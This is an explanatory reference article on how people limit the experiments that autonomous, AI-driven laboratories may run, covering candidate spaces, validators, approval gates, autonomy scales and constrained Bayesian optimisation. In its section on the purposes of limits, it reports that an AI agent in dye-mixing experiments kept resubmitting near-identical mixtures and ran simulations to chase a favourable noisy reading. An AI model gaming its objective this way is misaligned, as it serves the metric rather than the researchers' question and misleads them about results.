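# Limiting the experiments an autonomous laboratory may run as a form of human oversight

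## How autonomous laboratories choose experiments, and where people can set limits

In an autonomous (or self-driving) laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run at least part of them, and the results guide the next choice. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists use these laboratories to look for better reaction conditions, new materials or drug candidates with fewer experiments than trial and error would take. The idea predates the current wave of AI. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces it to the robots Adam, which tested hypotheses about yeast genes in the 2000s, and Eve, which searched for drug candidates in the 2010s and used the results of each round of experiments to choose the next.

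Once an autonomous laboratory is running, no person picks the individual experiments, but people can still limit them. They can fix in advance which experiments the software may choose from, have other software check each choice, or require a person's approval for some steps. It is less clear whether these limits give people real control when the software is a language model that can propose almost anything, or when people loosen the limits as the work goes on. That depends largely on how the laboratory chooses and runs its experiments.

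### One turn of the loop

Suppose a chemist wants the highest yield from a reaction (the share of the starting material that ends up as the wanted product) and can vary the temperature and the concentration of one reagent. She allows six temperatures, from 30 to 80 °C in steps of ten, and five concentrations, from 0.1 to 0.5 moles per litre. The 30 possible combinations form the candidate space, the set of experiments the software may choose from. The proposer is the algorithm or AI model that suggests the next experiment. A campaign is a series of experiments run towards one stated objective under one set of limits.

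Chemists call the steps of each cycle design, make, test and analyse. The proposer designs an experiment by picking conditions, such as 60 °C and 0.3 moles per litre. A robot makes the sample by dispensing the liquids and heating the vial. An instrument tests the product, and software analyses the signal to calculate a yield, perhaps 62%, which it passes back to the proposer. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person has usually still handled the step from analysis to the next design. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new inorganic materials, the loop runs past midnight with nobody in the room. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that if a rack jams there, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it from bed.

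The most common method for the design step is Bayesian optimisation. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, describe its two parts. A statistical model predicts the result of every experiment not yet run and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. An acquisition function then scores the candidates, and the highest-scoring one runs next. One simple acquisition function is

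score = predicted yield + *w* × uncertainty

where *w* sets how much the search values finding out something new. Suppose the model predicts 66%, give or take 3, at 60 °C and 0.4 moles per litre. At 80 °C and 0.5, the hottest and most concentrated corner, where there are no measurements yet, it predicts 58%, give or take 12. With *w* = 1 the scores are 69 and 70, and the hot corner runs next. With *w* = 0.5 they are 67.5 and 64, and it doesn't. So even a perfectly ordinary optimiser has a reason to visit the places about which it has least information, and these are often at the edge of what the chemist allowed. Nothing in the formula stands for a burst vial unless somebody puts it there.

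The chemist can set a limit at several points in this loop. She can remove 80 °C from the candidate space before the campaign starts. She can build the limit into the scoring, either as a hard constraint that excludes an experiment whatever its expected benefit or as a soft constraint that only lowers its score. Between the proposer and the instruments, she can place a validator, which is separate software that accepts or refuses each proposal by fixed rules. For instance, it could refuse any mixture within ten degrees of the solvent's boiling point. She can also add an approval gate, which stops work until a named person agrees. Any change she makes to the permitted limits after the campaign is approved is an amendment.

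The survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) counts an approval gate as mandatory only if the ordinary workflow cannot continue without it. Monitoring, emergency stops and reading the logs afterwards don't count, although people often confuse this kind of supervision with approval gates. The distinction matters most when nobody is paying attention, because work waits at a gate but keeps running if the only safeguard is an emergency stop.

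Approval gates take a lot of human time, though. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a catalyst campaign in which human reasoning took 34.7 person-hours over 160 experiments, or about 13 minutes each, while an AI agent took roughly one hour in total. Laboratories therefore face steady pressure to approve a whole campaign once and let it run.

### From a fixed grid to an agent that can ask for anything

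When a proposer picks points from a grid, the chemist may not foresee the order of the experiments, but every experiment will come from that grid. A language-model agent (a language model that can call software tools and act on the results over many steps) may propose experiments outside a fixed set, but it can also be confined to one. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of proposer inside the same candidate space. Their robot mixed red, yellow and blue food dye with water, always to a total of 250 microlitres, and tried to match a target pattern of light absorption. Each campaign ran for 48 mixtures and about four hours. Bayesian optimisation matched two of three targets, after 21 and 34 mixtures. An agent built on Claude Opus 5 matched all three, after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures.

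With one campaign per target and method, this is weak evidence about which proposer is better, but it is more useful for showing how a limit works. The agent could reason and write code as it liked, but it could send the robot only four volumes. If the volumes were whole microlitres, about 2.7 million mixtures were possible, and a person could still identify the worst of them, a well full of food colouring. The agent soon tested that extreme. After an equal mix of all four liquids, its next four experiments were 250 microlitres of each liquid alone, the four corners of the space. Testing the corners is sensible experimental design, so whoever sets a limit should expect the proposer to use everything it allows.

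A language model enlarges the candidate space only when people let it supply more than numbers for a fixed set of variables. *Mozi* (2026), a design for drug-discovery agents, treats the mismatch between what a model can generate and what a laboratory permits as the central governance problem. If the agent in the two-variable reaction may also choose one of 20 solvents and any two of 50 additives, the 30 possible experiments become 735,000. The chemist can't read them all, and her temperature range gives her less assurance than before, because some pair of additives may react violently at 30 °C.

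The early chemistry agents of 2023, Coscientist and ChemCrow, joined a language model to search, code and laboratory equipment or to specialist chemical software. They are history by now, and later agents have taken over more kinds of choice. La Agente Óptima, which sets up and supervises Bayesian optimisation campaigns, began a purely computational search for laser molecules with 360 candidates. After 16 results it widened the search to 2,592. In a flow-chemistry campaign the operator asked for greener conditions alongside a high yield, and the agent wrote the formula for "green" itself. When a liquid-formulation campaign fell short of its target, the agent recommended changing the ingredients. (Möller and colleagues also mention a study that coupled GPT-5 to a remote laboratory for six rounds of protein-synthesis experiments.)

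Agents can also change their methods. SynAgent, the system in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026), wrote two analysis tools during its first round and used them unchanged in the next 17 experiments. There is good reason to allow this. An agent with only predefined tools can reason only about quantities that somebody anticipated, and discoveries often involve others, so tight limits can prevent them. Qin and colleagues plan to give their agent access to the robot's programming interface so that it can devise physical procedures, which would mean it was no longer confined to four volumes.

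### Which decisions pass to the machine

Several groups have published scales of laboratory autonomy. King's scale is the clearest about what people still decide at each level. The last column of the table below applies it to the two-variable reaction.

| Level | What the software does | What people still decide | In the example reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculations and searches on request | The question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions | Software computes a yield |
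| 1 | One bounded task | The task, its inputs and what the result means | Software suggests a temperature; the chemist does the rest |
| 2 | Several linked tasks, including proposals | Which proposals to pursue, with repeated intervention | The chemist approves each run |
| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments in a predefined space | The objective, available actions and boundaries | Software works through the grid overnight |
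| 4 | Forms its own sub-questions in a broad domain | High-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points | Software investigates a by-product and switches solvent |
| 5 | Finds its own problems and invents methods | Nothing within the discovery process | Software drops the reaction for a more promising one |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for anyone who relies on limits. At level 3, a person has written down the space of possible experiments, as a list or as ranges, and can inspect it. At level 4, people have set a topic and some prohibitions, but nobody has considered most of the experiments the laboratory will eventually run. Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, whose scale is for large shared facilities such as X-ray sources, also marks a threshold between levels 3 and 4, where responsibility for safety passes from human validation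 to the algorithm. Le Houx asks for a formal safety case before anyone crosses that threshold, and considers level 5 an unacceptable risk for a facility with many users.

In *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery*, Hung, Yager and colleagues (2024) surveyed a small, self-selected sample of materials scientists. Only 26% were comfortable with automating their whole workflow. The rest wanted to keep tasks such as generating ideas, designing experiments and interpreting data for themselves. The level of automation also varies by field. Most automation in bioprocess engineering is still at levels 1 to 2, according to a review summarised by The Medicine Maker.

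These levels are not comparable across scales. Le Houx gives the A-Lab as an example of level 5, running without human supervision, while *Molecular LLM Agents* counts the same laboratory as evidence for level 3 out of 4. Sisson found that people there set the direction of inquiry and decided what to test next. A bigger difficulty is that a level mostly measures how often people intervene, not how much the laboratory is allowed to do. In *Molecular LLM Agents*, limits set at the start do not count as human gates, so a system choosing overnight among 30 mild reactions and a system free to use anything in the chemical store could both reach level 3. The survey does add that a level means something only relative to a stated domain of tools, instruments and safety constraints. The scale in *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) includes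 a domain in its definition of level 4, a closed loop "within a predefined safe domain", but this leaves open how wide that domain is.

### Three purposes of a limit

A limit may be meant to prevent accidents, prevent harmful or prohibited work, or keep the research on its intended question. A limit that serves one of these purposes may not serve the others.

The most familiar limits are those meant to prevent accidents. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) lists typical ones: container volumes, clearances between moving parts, maximum stirring speeds, and tables of chemicals that must not be mixed. A temperature cap, another limit of this kind, may stop a vial from boiling over, but it doesn't prevent the synthesis of a nerve agent precursor that can be made safely at 40 °C. A list of banned substances can block the precursor, but it doesn't stop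 a chemist from boiling a permitted solvent.

Misuse needs its own limits because, as *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) points out, automation that lowers the barrier for legitimate researchers also lowers it for everyone else. Some systems have no such limits. Liu and colleagues' agent ran a campaign in Toronto under limits that a researcher approved at the start, but they describe their checks as "operational rather than chemical". The checks control what reaches the instrument and do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous.

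Keeping research on its question is the hardest purpose to turn into a rule. Canty, Bennett and colleagues, in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, give the example of "optimize for sustainability", which someone has to translate into measurable stand-ins such as toxicity scores or waste. An optimiser can then do well on the stand-in and badly on the goal. The dye experiments contain a small case of this. Once the agent had concluded that the remaining error was measurement noise, it kept submitting nearly identical mixtures in the hope of a favourable reading, and for the third target it ran simulations to work out how best to get lucky. Every one of those mixtures was harmless and permitted. They taught the researchers very little about dye. (In fairness to the agent, the task was to get the error as low as possible.)

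La Agente Óptima's green score raises the same issue. It penalised the use of catalyst, reagents and light, and Möller and colleagues found it similar to scores that operators had designed for earlier campaigns. The score seems reasonable, but it helped determine what the campaign looked for, and limits on temperatures or volumes would not have ruled out a bad one.

### Four tests of meaningful oversight

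An autonomy level does not show whether people control what a laboratory does, so this reference uses the following four more direct tests. They are its own working criteria, not an established standard.

1. A person can foresee the worst permitted experiment.
2. Something outside the proposer enforces the limit.
3. Widening the limit takes an informed human decision.
4. The record shows who decided what.

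People can foresee the worst experiment a laboratory might run without reviewing every candidate. A cap on quantity can make this much easier, because 250 microlitres of almost anything makes only a small fire. The same cap is much less reassuring for a potent toxin, so its value depends on the purpose of the limit. Even when a chemist correctly foresees the worst case, they can still wrongly accept the risk.

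Limits have to be enforced outside the system that proposes experiments, because a language model may misinterpret, lose track of or reason its way around an instruction in its prompt. The flow-chemistry platform that La Agente Óptima used has two checks that the agent cannot bypass. A separate service compares the proposed conditions with what the equipment can do, and a technician on site must certify the layout of the vials before any chemistry can begin.

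The most important word in the third test is "informed". Someone who approves expanding a search from 360 candidates to 2,592 is approving 2,232 new experiments, but they won't know what those experiments are if they see only the two totals. That may be fine for calculations on a computer. For reactions in a shared building, the person would need to know what the new experiments are and whether any of them is more dangerous than the most dangerous of the original 360.

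King asks that the record distinguish human from machine contributions and give the reasons for selecting each experiment. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* explains that this is difficult because it becomes unclear who is answerable for a decision when agents act across several institutions. If a log shows a new temperature limit with no name beside it, a reader cannot tell whether a chemist or the software raised the limit.

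A laboratory can pass all four tests for one purpose and fail them for another. The chemist with the 30-point grid may know exactly how hot her worst experiment can get, and have a validator that enforces that limit and a signed record of every change. But if the proposer can also choose reagents, and the forbidden ones are listed only in its prompt, she has good oversight of overheating accidents and almost none of misuse.

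## Writing down which experiments are permitted

Somebody has to write a limit down before software can enforce it, and the form they choose determines what a reviewer can learn by reading it. A candidate space is usually written as a list of named experiments, a set of numerical ranges, a list of reagents with permitted amounts, a rule that generates candidates, or a mixture of these. A one-line rule can permit more experiments than anybody could read in a year, so the length of the document is a poor guide to how many experiments a reviewer is approving.

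### Lists, ranges, reagents and rules

A list of named experiments is the easiest kind of written permission to review. *Inside a Self-Driving Lab for Materials Discovery* describes a search for laser materials in which researchers designed 252 molecules, calculated their properties and chose 51 for a robot to synthesise. At ten minutes per molecule, a chemist could review all 51 in eight and a half hours. The names don't specify the by-products, the procedure or the hazards of compounds that may never have been made before. In this campaign, one type of coupling reaction produced all the molecules, so a reviewer could check the procedure once. A list of products gives less assurance when software also chooses how to make them. According to the review *Artificial intelligence-driven autonomous laboratory for accelerating chemical discovery*, the A-Lab worked from a fixed list of target materials,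 but machine-learning models chose the starting materials and temperatures.

A reviewer can inspect the ends of numerical ranges. The flow-chemistry campaign that La Agente Óptima ran had seven variables: five possible photocatalysts, two possible activators, three reagent doses, the light intensity and the time in the reactor. Five of these are numbers with a lowest and a highest value, which gives 32 combinations of extremes. Combining these with the ten pairings of photocatalyst and activator gives 320 corner experiments, few enough for a patient chemist to go through. The corners are often the worst cases, but not always. A solvent's vapour burns only when its concentration in air lies between two limits, so the middle of a range can be more dangerous than either end.

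A written range can also differ from what the equipment can do. In the agent's liquid-formulation campaign, a robot mixed ethanol and a detergent in water and measured the angle at which a droplet met a surface. The campaign began with a range of 0 to 60% ethanol, but with two stock solutions the robot could guarantee mixtures only up to 50%, and the operator had left this limit out of the brief. The optimiser suggested 60%, the robot's software rejected it, and the campaign program recorded the rejection as the worst possible angle, 180°. Möller and colleagues found that the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol, although the best results later came from mixtures with more than 30%. Nobody was in danger, but an error of ten percentage points in the written range misdirected the rest of that campaign.

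A reagent list lets a reviewer look up each substance, but it doesn't show what the substances do to each other or to the equipment. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkroba and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory that screens battery solvents inside a nitrogen-filled glovebox. Most plastic plates sold for this kind of work are meant for watery biological samples. When the researchers tested solvents by hand in a polystyrene plate, a common paint solvent turned its well black almost at once, and ethyl methyl carbonate, one of the most common battery solvents, did the same within ten days. The paint solvent also seemed to dissolve a second kind of plastic overnight. A reviewer could approve every solvent on the list and still miss this problem, because the list doesn't normally include the plate, which is effectively an ingredient in every experiment.

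Rules permit the most experiments for the fewest words. The agent's search for laser molecules drew on published catalogues of 42 end groups, 68 bridges and 162 cores, and joined them in the symmetrical order end–bridge–core–bridge–end. Those 272 fragments generate 462,672 molecules. A person can read the rule and test it on known cases. Möller and colleagues compared its output with 1,129 reference molecules, and all of them matched. The test shows that the rule joins fragments correctly, but it covers about a quarter of one percent of the space and would not reveal whether a product was toxic or unstable. (The campaign was purely computational, so it didn't need to.)

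A rule may also permit many materials that can't exist. In another computational campaign, the agent looked for metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals built from nodes and links, that could separate xenon from krypton. It treated the network pattern, the node and the link as independent choices, as the operator's brief had. Seven patterns, 40 nodes and 10 links gave 2,800 candidates. But each node fits only patterns with the right number of connections, so only 420 candidates could be built, and half of the first 30 evaluations went to impossible ones. The agent then replaced the rule with a list of 109 named combinations, and the next 50 evaluations all succeeded. The list was also far easier to review, since 85% of the original candidates couldn't be built.

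### Approving reagents does not approve mixtures

Suppose a chemist approves 20 reagents, each in any of five amounts: 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 microlitres. She has made 20 decisions. If the proposer may mix any two reagents, it has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs to choose from. If it may mix any four, there are 4,845 ways to choose the reagents and 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 ways to choose the amounts, so the number of permitted mixtures is

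4,845 × 625 = 3,028,125.

She would need almost six years to read all the mixtures at one minute each, without sleep. Running them all at the Argonne laboratory's rate of 768 samples a week would take about 76 years. Any campaign will therefore run a tiny fraction of the mixtures she approved, and she doesn't know which ones.

Now suppose the proposer suggests five more reagents and she finds each of them harmless on its own. Permitting them brings the total to 25 reagents, which allow 300 pairs and 7,906,250 four-reagent mixtures. Her five decisions have added 110 pairs and 4,878,125 mixtures, more mixtures than the original 20 reagents allowed. Every added mixture contains at least one new reagent, so even a complete review of the old mixtures would not have covered any of them.

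The numbers matter because a mixture's hazard depends on how its parts react, so harmless reagents can make a dangerous mixture. Bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner are each safe enough to sell in a supermarket, but together they give off chlorine gas.

The chemist can shrink the space with rules. The table below starts from the original 20 reagents and adds the rules one at a time. It assumes that she forbids ten pairs of reagents, with no reagent in more than one pair. The first three rows assume a fixed temperature.

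| What the proposer may choose | Permitted experiments |
|---|---|
| Any four of the 20 reagents, in any of the five amounts | 3,028,125 |
| The same, without the ten forbidden pairs | 2,100,000 |
| The same, with at most 80 microlitres in total | 235,200 |
| The same, at any of six temperatures from 30 to 80 °C | 1,411,200 |
| The same, at 30 or 40 °C only | 470,400 |

Only the rule on pairs removes combinations of chemicals, and the chemist can check it because she could work through 190 pairs in a day. But it leaves 960 sets of three reagents and 3,360 sets of four in which every pair is compatible. Two reagents that barely react with each other may react violently once a third acts as a catalyst. Her judgement of each pair also holds only for the amounts and temperatures she had in mind.

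The cap on volume removes almost nine-tenths of the remaining options, but it excludes none of the 3,360 sets of four reagents, because four portions of 10 microlitres total only 40 microlitres. The cap mainly limits the size of an accident. It does little to restrict catalysts, which work in very small amounts. In the flow-chemistry campaign, for example, the operator's files allowed between one and four units of photocatalyst per thousand units of starting material.

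The temperature cap slows most reactions, but it limits only the heater, so a reaction that releases heat quickly enough can still take the liquid above 40 °C. The optimiser may choose such reactions more often than it would by picking at random from the permitted experiments. If its objective is a high yield in a short time, it will favour fast reactions, which release their heat quickly.

Even with all these rules, the chemist can't read all 470,400 experiments. But she can describe the worst of them much better than before. It would use at most 80 microlitres, heated to no more than 40 °C, and contain no pair of reagents that she knows to be incompatible. She still can't rule out an unrecorded reaction among three or four reagents. To exclude that risk, she would have to go back to a list of named mixtures, and even then she would be relying on what chemists know about each one.

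### Hazards outside the recipe

The counting example treats an experiment as a set of ingredients, amounts and temperatures. This leaves out how materials are handled, which can also cause accidents. Leong, Griesbach and colleagues argue in their review *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024; journal version 2025) that as autonomous laboratories take on a wider range of chemistry, they need safeguards against everything from near-misses to catastrophic failures.

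*PREVENT* (2025), a paper on mobile robot chemists, lists spills, broken glassware and contaminated gloves as hazards that can lead to toxic exposure, fire or an explosion. The robots' navigation sensors do not detect objects as small as a vial on the floor. A robot may also drop a vial, or pick up a rack in which one vial is out of place, and carry on without detecting the mistake. From then on it is running an experiment that nobody approved, even though its instructions all come from the permitted space. *Chemist Eye* (2025) adds collisions with people and the fire risk from the robots' lithium batteries. At Argonne, a slight misalignment caused a liquid-handling robot to lift an entire plate of samples when it went to fetch more liquid.

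Some of these hazards need sensors and interlocks, but a written space can deal with others if its author treats the equipment as part of the experiment. The author can specify which plastic may hold which solvent, how full a well may be and the order in which the robot adds liquids. Waste is easy to forget. A rule that forbids putting an oxidiser and a solvent in the same vial does not stop them from mixing in the waste bottle after being used in different experiments.

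No document can list every action in advance, so it needs a rule for the actions it doesn't mention. Le Cong of Stanford University told GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, that he recommends adding a sentence to an AI's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This is a sensible default because a person then decides about anything the document omits. Like any instruction in a prompt, it is safer if a separate program also enforces it, here by refusing every unlisted action.

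### When an AI drafts the limits

So far a chemist has written the limits herself. La Agente Óptima does much of that work instead. The records Möller and colleagues published let readers separate what people supplied from what the agent added.

| Campaign | What people supplied | What the agent wrote | What people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser molecules (computed) | Fragment catalogues and reference molecules | The assembly rule, the first 360 candidates and the method for adding more | The evaluation budget and the expansion |
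| Porous crystals (computed) | Nine network patterns, general goals and a budget | The choice of nodes and links, and both scoring formulas | The switch to a list of compatible combinations |
| Liquid formulation | Two ingredients, a target angle, budgets and, later, the missing hardware limit | The first two mixtures, most optimiser settings and the handling of failures | Each batch of experiments and each revision |
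| Flow chemistry | Reagents, dose ranges, stock concentrations and measurement settings | The seven-variable space, the "green" score, six starting experiments and the requests to the machine | The start of the campaign and the contents of the vials |

In the flow-chemistry campaign, people kept a good deal of control because the operator set the outer boundary before the agent wrote anything. The agent's draft stayed inside that boundary and was narrower in one respect. The operator had allowed any light intensity from 0 to 100%, but the agent found that the reactor accepted only five settings and used those. Ordinary software can check whether everything in such a draft falls within the operator's bounds, so a person can give meaningful approval without reading the agent's code.

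In the porous-crystal campaign, by contrast, the operator named the network patterns, but the agent searched a database for the nodes and links and decided which to include. Nobody had recorded outside the draft which building blocks were acceptable, so anyone approving it would have had to judge the draft itself. This hardly matters for crystals that exist only in a computer, but with real reagents, the AI would have written the list of what was permitted and the person would only have failed to object. The same problem could arise in the Toronto system of Liu and colleagues, where an agent drafts the campaign's operating limits from an expert's requirements for the expert to approve.

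Omissions from a draft are particularly hard to notice. Before the flow-chemistry campaign began, the operator asked the agent for a sample request to show to a colleague in the laboratory. The sample gave the reagents, doses, light intensity and many settings for the nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer, the instrument that would measure the yield. It did not specify a measurement protocol, so the spectrometer would use its default, but the chemistry needed a protocol for fluorine. The agent later mentioned that the default might be worth confirming. The first run then failed because one of the other settings did not suit the default protocol. The agent changed that setting, and the operator, who realised that the protocol was wrong, had to tell it to undo the change.

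The mistake did little harm, and the operator caught it, but a missing line about cooling or stirring would have been just as hard to spot. A chemist who writes a procedure from scratch has to decide how to cool the reaction, but may never think about cooling when reading somebody else's draft that looks complete.

The operator in the liquid-formulation campaign also contributed information the agent didn't have, which was that the robot could not exceed 50% ethanol. So a reviewer adds most when they know the equipment and the chemistry well enough to correct the draft, and not everybody who works in an autonomous laboratory does. *Chemist Eye* notes that these laboratories often bring in engineers and computer scientists who may not have a chemist's background in safety. If one of them approves a reagent list written by an AI, the record will contain a name and a date, but perhaps nobody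 with the relevant knowledge will have considered the reagents.

This suggests having people write the list of acceptable reagents, the forbidden pairs and the maximum quantities first, then letting the AI design a campaign within those limits. The AI can still propose loosening them. However, four campaigns with attentive operators are limited evidence of how well people review such drafts. The records show the mistakes that somebody caught, but not how many similar ones a busier operator would miss.

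### What narrow limits cost

A tight boundary can exclude the best experiment as easily as a dangerous one. The liquid-formulation campaign had a target angle of 65°, give or take one degree. Its best result, 67.8°, came from the mixture with the most ethanol that the robot could guarantee, right at the edge of the permitted range. An optimum at the edge often means that better results lie beyond it, and the agent concluded that the target was probably out of reach with these two ingredients. (Even that is uncertain. Three measurements of one mixture differed by 2.2°, and the best result missed the target window by only 1.8°. The agent itself recommended repeating the measurement.)

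*Agentic Systems for Sample-Efficient Drug Formulation Design* argues for wider spaces in general, on the grounds that drug developers typically explore only a "small, familiar, and conservative subset" of the possible formulations and so miss ones that differ from what already exists. People also understand the hazards of familiar ingredients best, so a cautious reviewer will tend to favour the region that others have already searched.

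The porous-crystal campaign shows how easily this can happen. When the agent replaced its faulty rule with 109 named combinations, it kept only the one network pattern that had produced successes. But every candidate it had tried with the other six patterns was impossible to build, so it had no valid measurement of any of those patterns. It dropped 360 buildable candidates without testing any of them. The second campaign was much more efficient but improved the best score only slightly, from 0.487 to 0.502. The operator had agreed to the change, which was a good one for avoiding failed evaluations.

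Avoiding failed experiments is a different aim from avoiding accidents, and it can lead to worse results. On the flow-chemistry platform, an earlier campaign directed by people had no yield in 27 of its 50 experiments but eventually reached a yield of 70.9%. The agent had two such failures in 23 experiments and reached 58.8%. The comparison is imperfect because the agent ran fewer experiments and spent most of them pursuing its green score as well as yield. Still, a harmless experiment that produces nothing uses some reagent and about an hour, and there is no safety reason to exclude it.

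An AI system that is allowed to search widely may still search narrowly. In the catalyst campaign that Möller and colleagues describe, a language model working with 25 variables concentrated on a narrow group of formulations and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The human experts tried more varied formulations within the same budget and found a catalyst that was more active, on average, than those from two runs of the model. A 2025 study that they cite found that agents performed about equally well when the researchers shuffled the experimental results, which suggests that the agents were relying on prior knowledge. Where that is so, a wider space of permitted experiments gives a reviewer more to worry about without adding much discovery.

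A small set of permitted experiments can also produce surprising results if the experiments are varied. The two most promising molecules in the laser-material search emitted light in the near infrared, beyond 700 nanometres, where efficient organic emitters are rare, and both came from families that few researchers had explored for lasers. Both were on the list of 51 that people had chosen in advance. The researchers varied the building blocks and kept the same robotic procedure throughout, so a reviewer had to consider many new products but only one way of making them.

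The number of permitted experiments is therefore a poor measure of both potential discovery and danger. If the chemist with 20 reagents allows amounts in steps of 5 microlitres instead of 10, still between 10 and 50, her 3,028,125 possible mixtures become 31,788,045. She has about ten times as many experiments, but no new combinations of reagents and no larger amount of any reagent. If she keeps the original steps and adds one reagent, she gains only 712,500 mixtures, but they include 20 new pairs of reagents, any of which might be hazardous enough to forbid.

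## Building the limits into the algorithm that picks experiments

A written limit has no effect on which experiments the algorithm proposes until somebody builds it into the software. Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* that most optimisation tools treat every combination of the allowed values as available. If a chemist enters a temperature range of 10 to 100 °C and two solvents, water and tetrahydrofuran, such a tool will treat 100 °C as an option for both. That may be acceptable for water, but tetrahydrofuran boils at 66 °C.

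The boiling point is a known constraint, meaning software can check it before an experiment runs. An unknown constraint can be discovered only by running experiments. For example, nobody may know whether a new molecule is stable enough to measure until somebody tries to make it. A reviewer has much less to inspect when a constraint is unknown, because there is no written rule to read. There are only a model's predictions, which change after every experiment.

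### Choosing only from the permitted experiments

With a known constraint, the proposer keeps its acquisition function but has fewer experiments to choose from:

next experiment = the permitted *x* with the highest *a*(*x*)

Here *x* is a set of experimental conditions and *a*(*x*) is its score. In the 30-point grid described earlier, the corner at 80 °C scored 70 and an experiment at 60 °C scored 69. If the chemist removes 80 °C, 25 experiments remain, including the one at 60 °C. The software never scores the corner, so it cannot choose that experiment, however high the predicted yield.

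*Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery Through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) notes that software can score every possible experiment when the space is small. Larger spaces need a search routine, which is hard to keep inside the permitted region. Hickman and colleagues solved this problem for two planners that their group had built: Phoenics, which handles continuous variables such as temperature, and Gryffin, which also handles choices such as the solvent. The user writes a short function that takes a proposed experiment and returns "permitted" or "not permitted", and the planner uses it to restrict its search.

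1. It draws experiments at random from the whole space and discards those that the function refuses, until it has enough starting points.
2. It moves each starting point in small steps towards better scores, and stops as soon as a step would leave the permitted region. For a choice such as the solvent, it tries random changes and keeps only those that improve the score and satisfy the function.
3. It proposes the best-scoring experiment it has found.

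Another version uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters good candidates to produce new ones. When a new candidate falls outside the permitted region, the software moves it back to the boundary.

The first step becomes slow when the rules permit very little, and Hickman and colleagues advise against permitted regions smaller than about 1% of the whole. The region permitted to the chemist with 20 reagents would be larger than that. Her rules left about 2.6% of the experiments possible with four reagents, five amounts and six temperatures (470,400 of 18,168,750), so about one random draw in 39 would be permitted.

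The 2022 tests were all simulations. In the first, every planner stayed within its constraints in 100 runs on each of eight mathematical functions. The second simulated a flow reactor that attaches chemical groups to buckminsterfullerene, a ball-shaped carbon molecule, for use in solar cells. Each of the reactor's two liquids could flow at up to 200 microlitres per minute, but their total had to stay between 10 and 310, and neither flow could be more than twice the other. Those rules left about 40% of the possible flow combinations. Gryffin stayed within them and found cheap, high-yield conditions faster than the methods it was compared with. In the third test, a rule cut 1,408 candidate battery molecules to the 959 that looked easiest to make.

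The planners predictably followed the constraints, since they can't return an experiment that the function rejects. More usefully, the tests showed that the constraints did not spoil the search. But they could not show whether a constraint was the right one. For instance, the battery rule allowed a molecule only if another model predicted a more than 90% chance that planning software could find a way to make it. The planner enforced this rule perfectly, but the rule relied on a prediction that could be wrong.

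One of the mathematical tests also shows why a limit needs a safety margin. The constraint excluded the best point, and the best permitted points lay along the boundary. In that situation, an optimiser would tend to run experiments repeatedly at the boundary. If a chemist believes that a mixture becomes dangerous at 50 °C, a limit of 49 °C could lead to a whole campaign at 49 °C.

The margin also has to cover the difference between a setting and what happens in the apparatus. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, warn that the temperature of the surface on which a film grows can differ substantially from the heater's setting. A hard constraint on the setting therefore doesn't guarantee that the surface stays within the same limit.

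Subject to those cautions, constrained selection is now the standard advice. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend removing unsafe temperatures, impossible compositions and anything beyond an instrument's limits from the search space before the algorithm scores any candidates. The permitted region can also be defined by similarity to known examples instead of by a list or a range. Yu and colleagues describe AntBO, a planner for antibody design that searches only among sequences similar to antibodies already known to be practical. Such a limit is easy to state even when the space is far too large to list, but what it permits depends entirely on how the software measures similarity.

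### Limits that a high score can override

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a typical formula for choosing the next experiment, with risk as a soft constraint:

score = expected benefit + *η* × information gained − *λ* × cost − *κ* × risk

The three Greek letters are weights that somebody has to choose. Suppose the benefit is in percentage points of yield, the risk is the probability that a vial bursts, and *κ* is 100. A 5% chance of a burst vial then lowers an experiment's score by five points. If that experiment is expected to give six points more yield than a harmless alternative, and the two are otherwise equal, the algorithm picks the risky one. Whoever set *κ* to 100 decided, perhaps without noticing, that six points of yield were worth a 5% chance of a burst vial.

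A limit that the algorithm can override is useful, though, when the limit is only a preference. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a campaign to grow films of lanthanum aluminate, in which the researchers expected the best results from equal amounts of lanthanum and aluminium. They lowered the scores of conditions outside the expected range but did not exclude them. The search reached a good film within 15 growth runs, compared with 43 without the weighting. The best conditions were slightly outside the expected range, so a hard constraint would have excluded them. The review therefore recommends hard constraints for conditions that would damage an instrument or are physically impossible, and soft ones for boundaries that rest on approximate theory or limited data.

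### Learning limits from failed experiments

When nobody knows which conditions will make experiments fail, the software can try to learn them. The simplest method is to score each failed experiment as the worst result seen so far, so that the optimiser avoids similar conditions. Wakabayashi and Otsuka report that a campaign using this method produced record-quality films of strontium ruthenate, a magnetic metal, in 35 growth runs. But the method can mislead the optimiser, as a similar one did in La Agente Óptima's liquid-formulation campaign after the robot rejected the 60% ethanol mixture.

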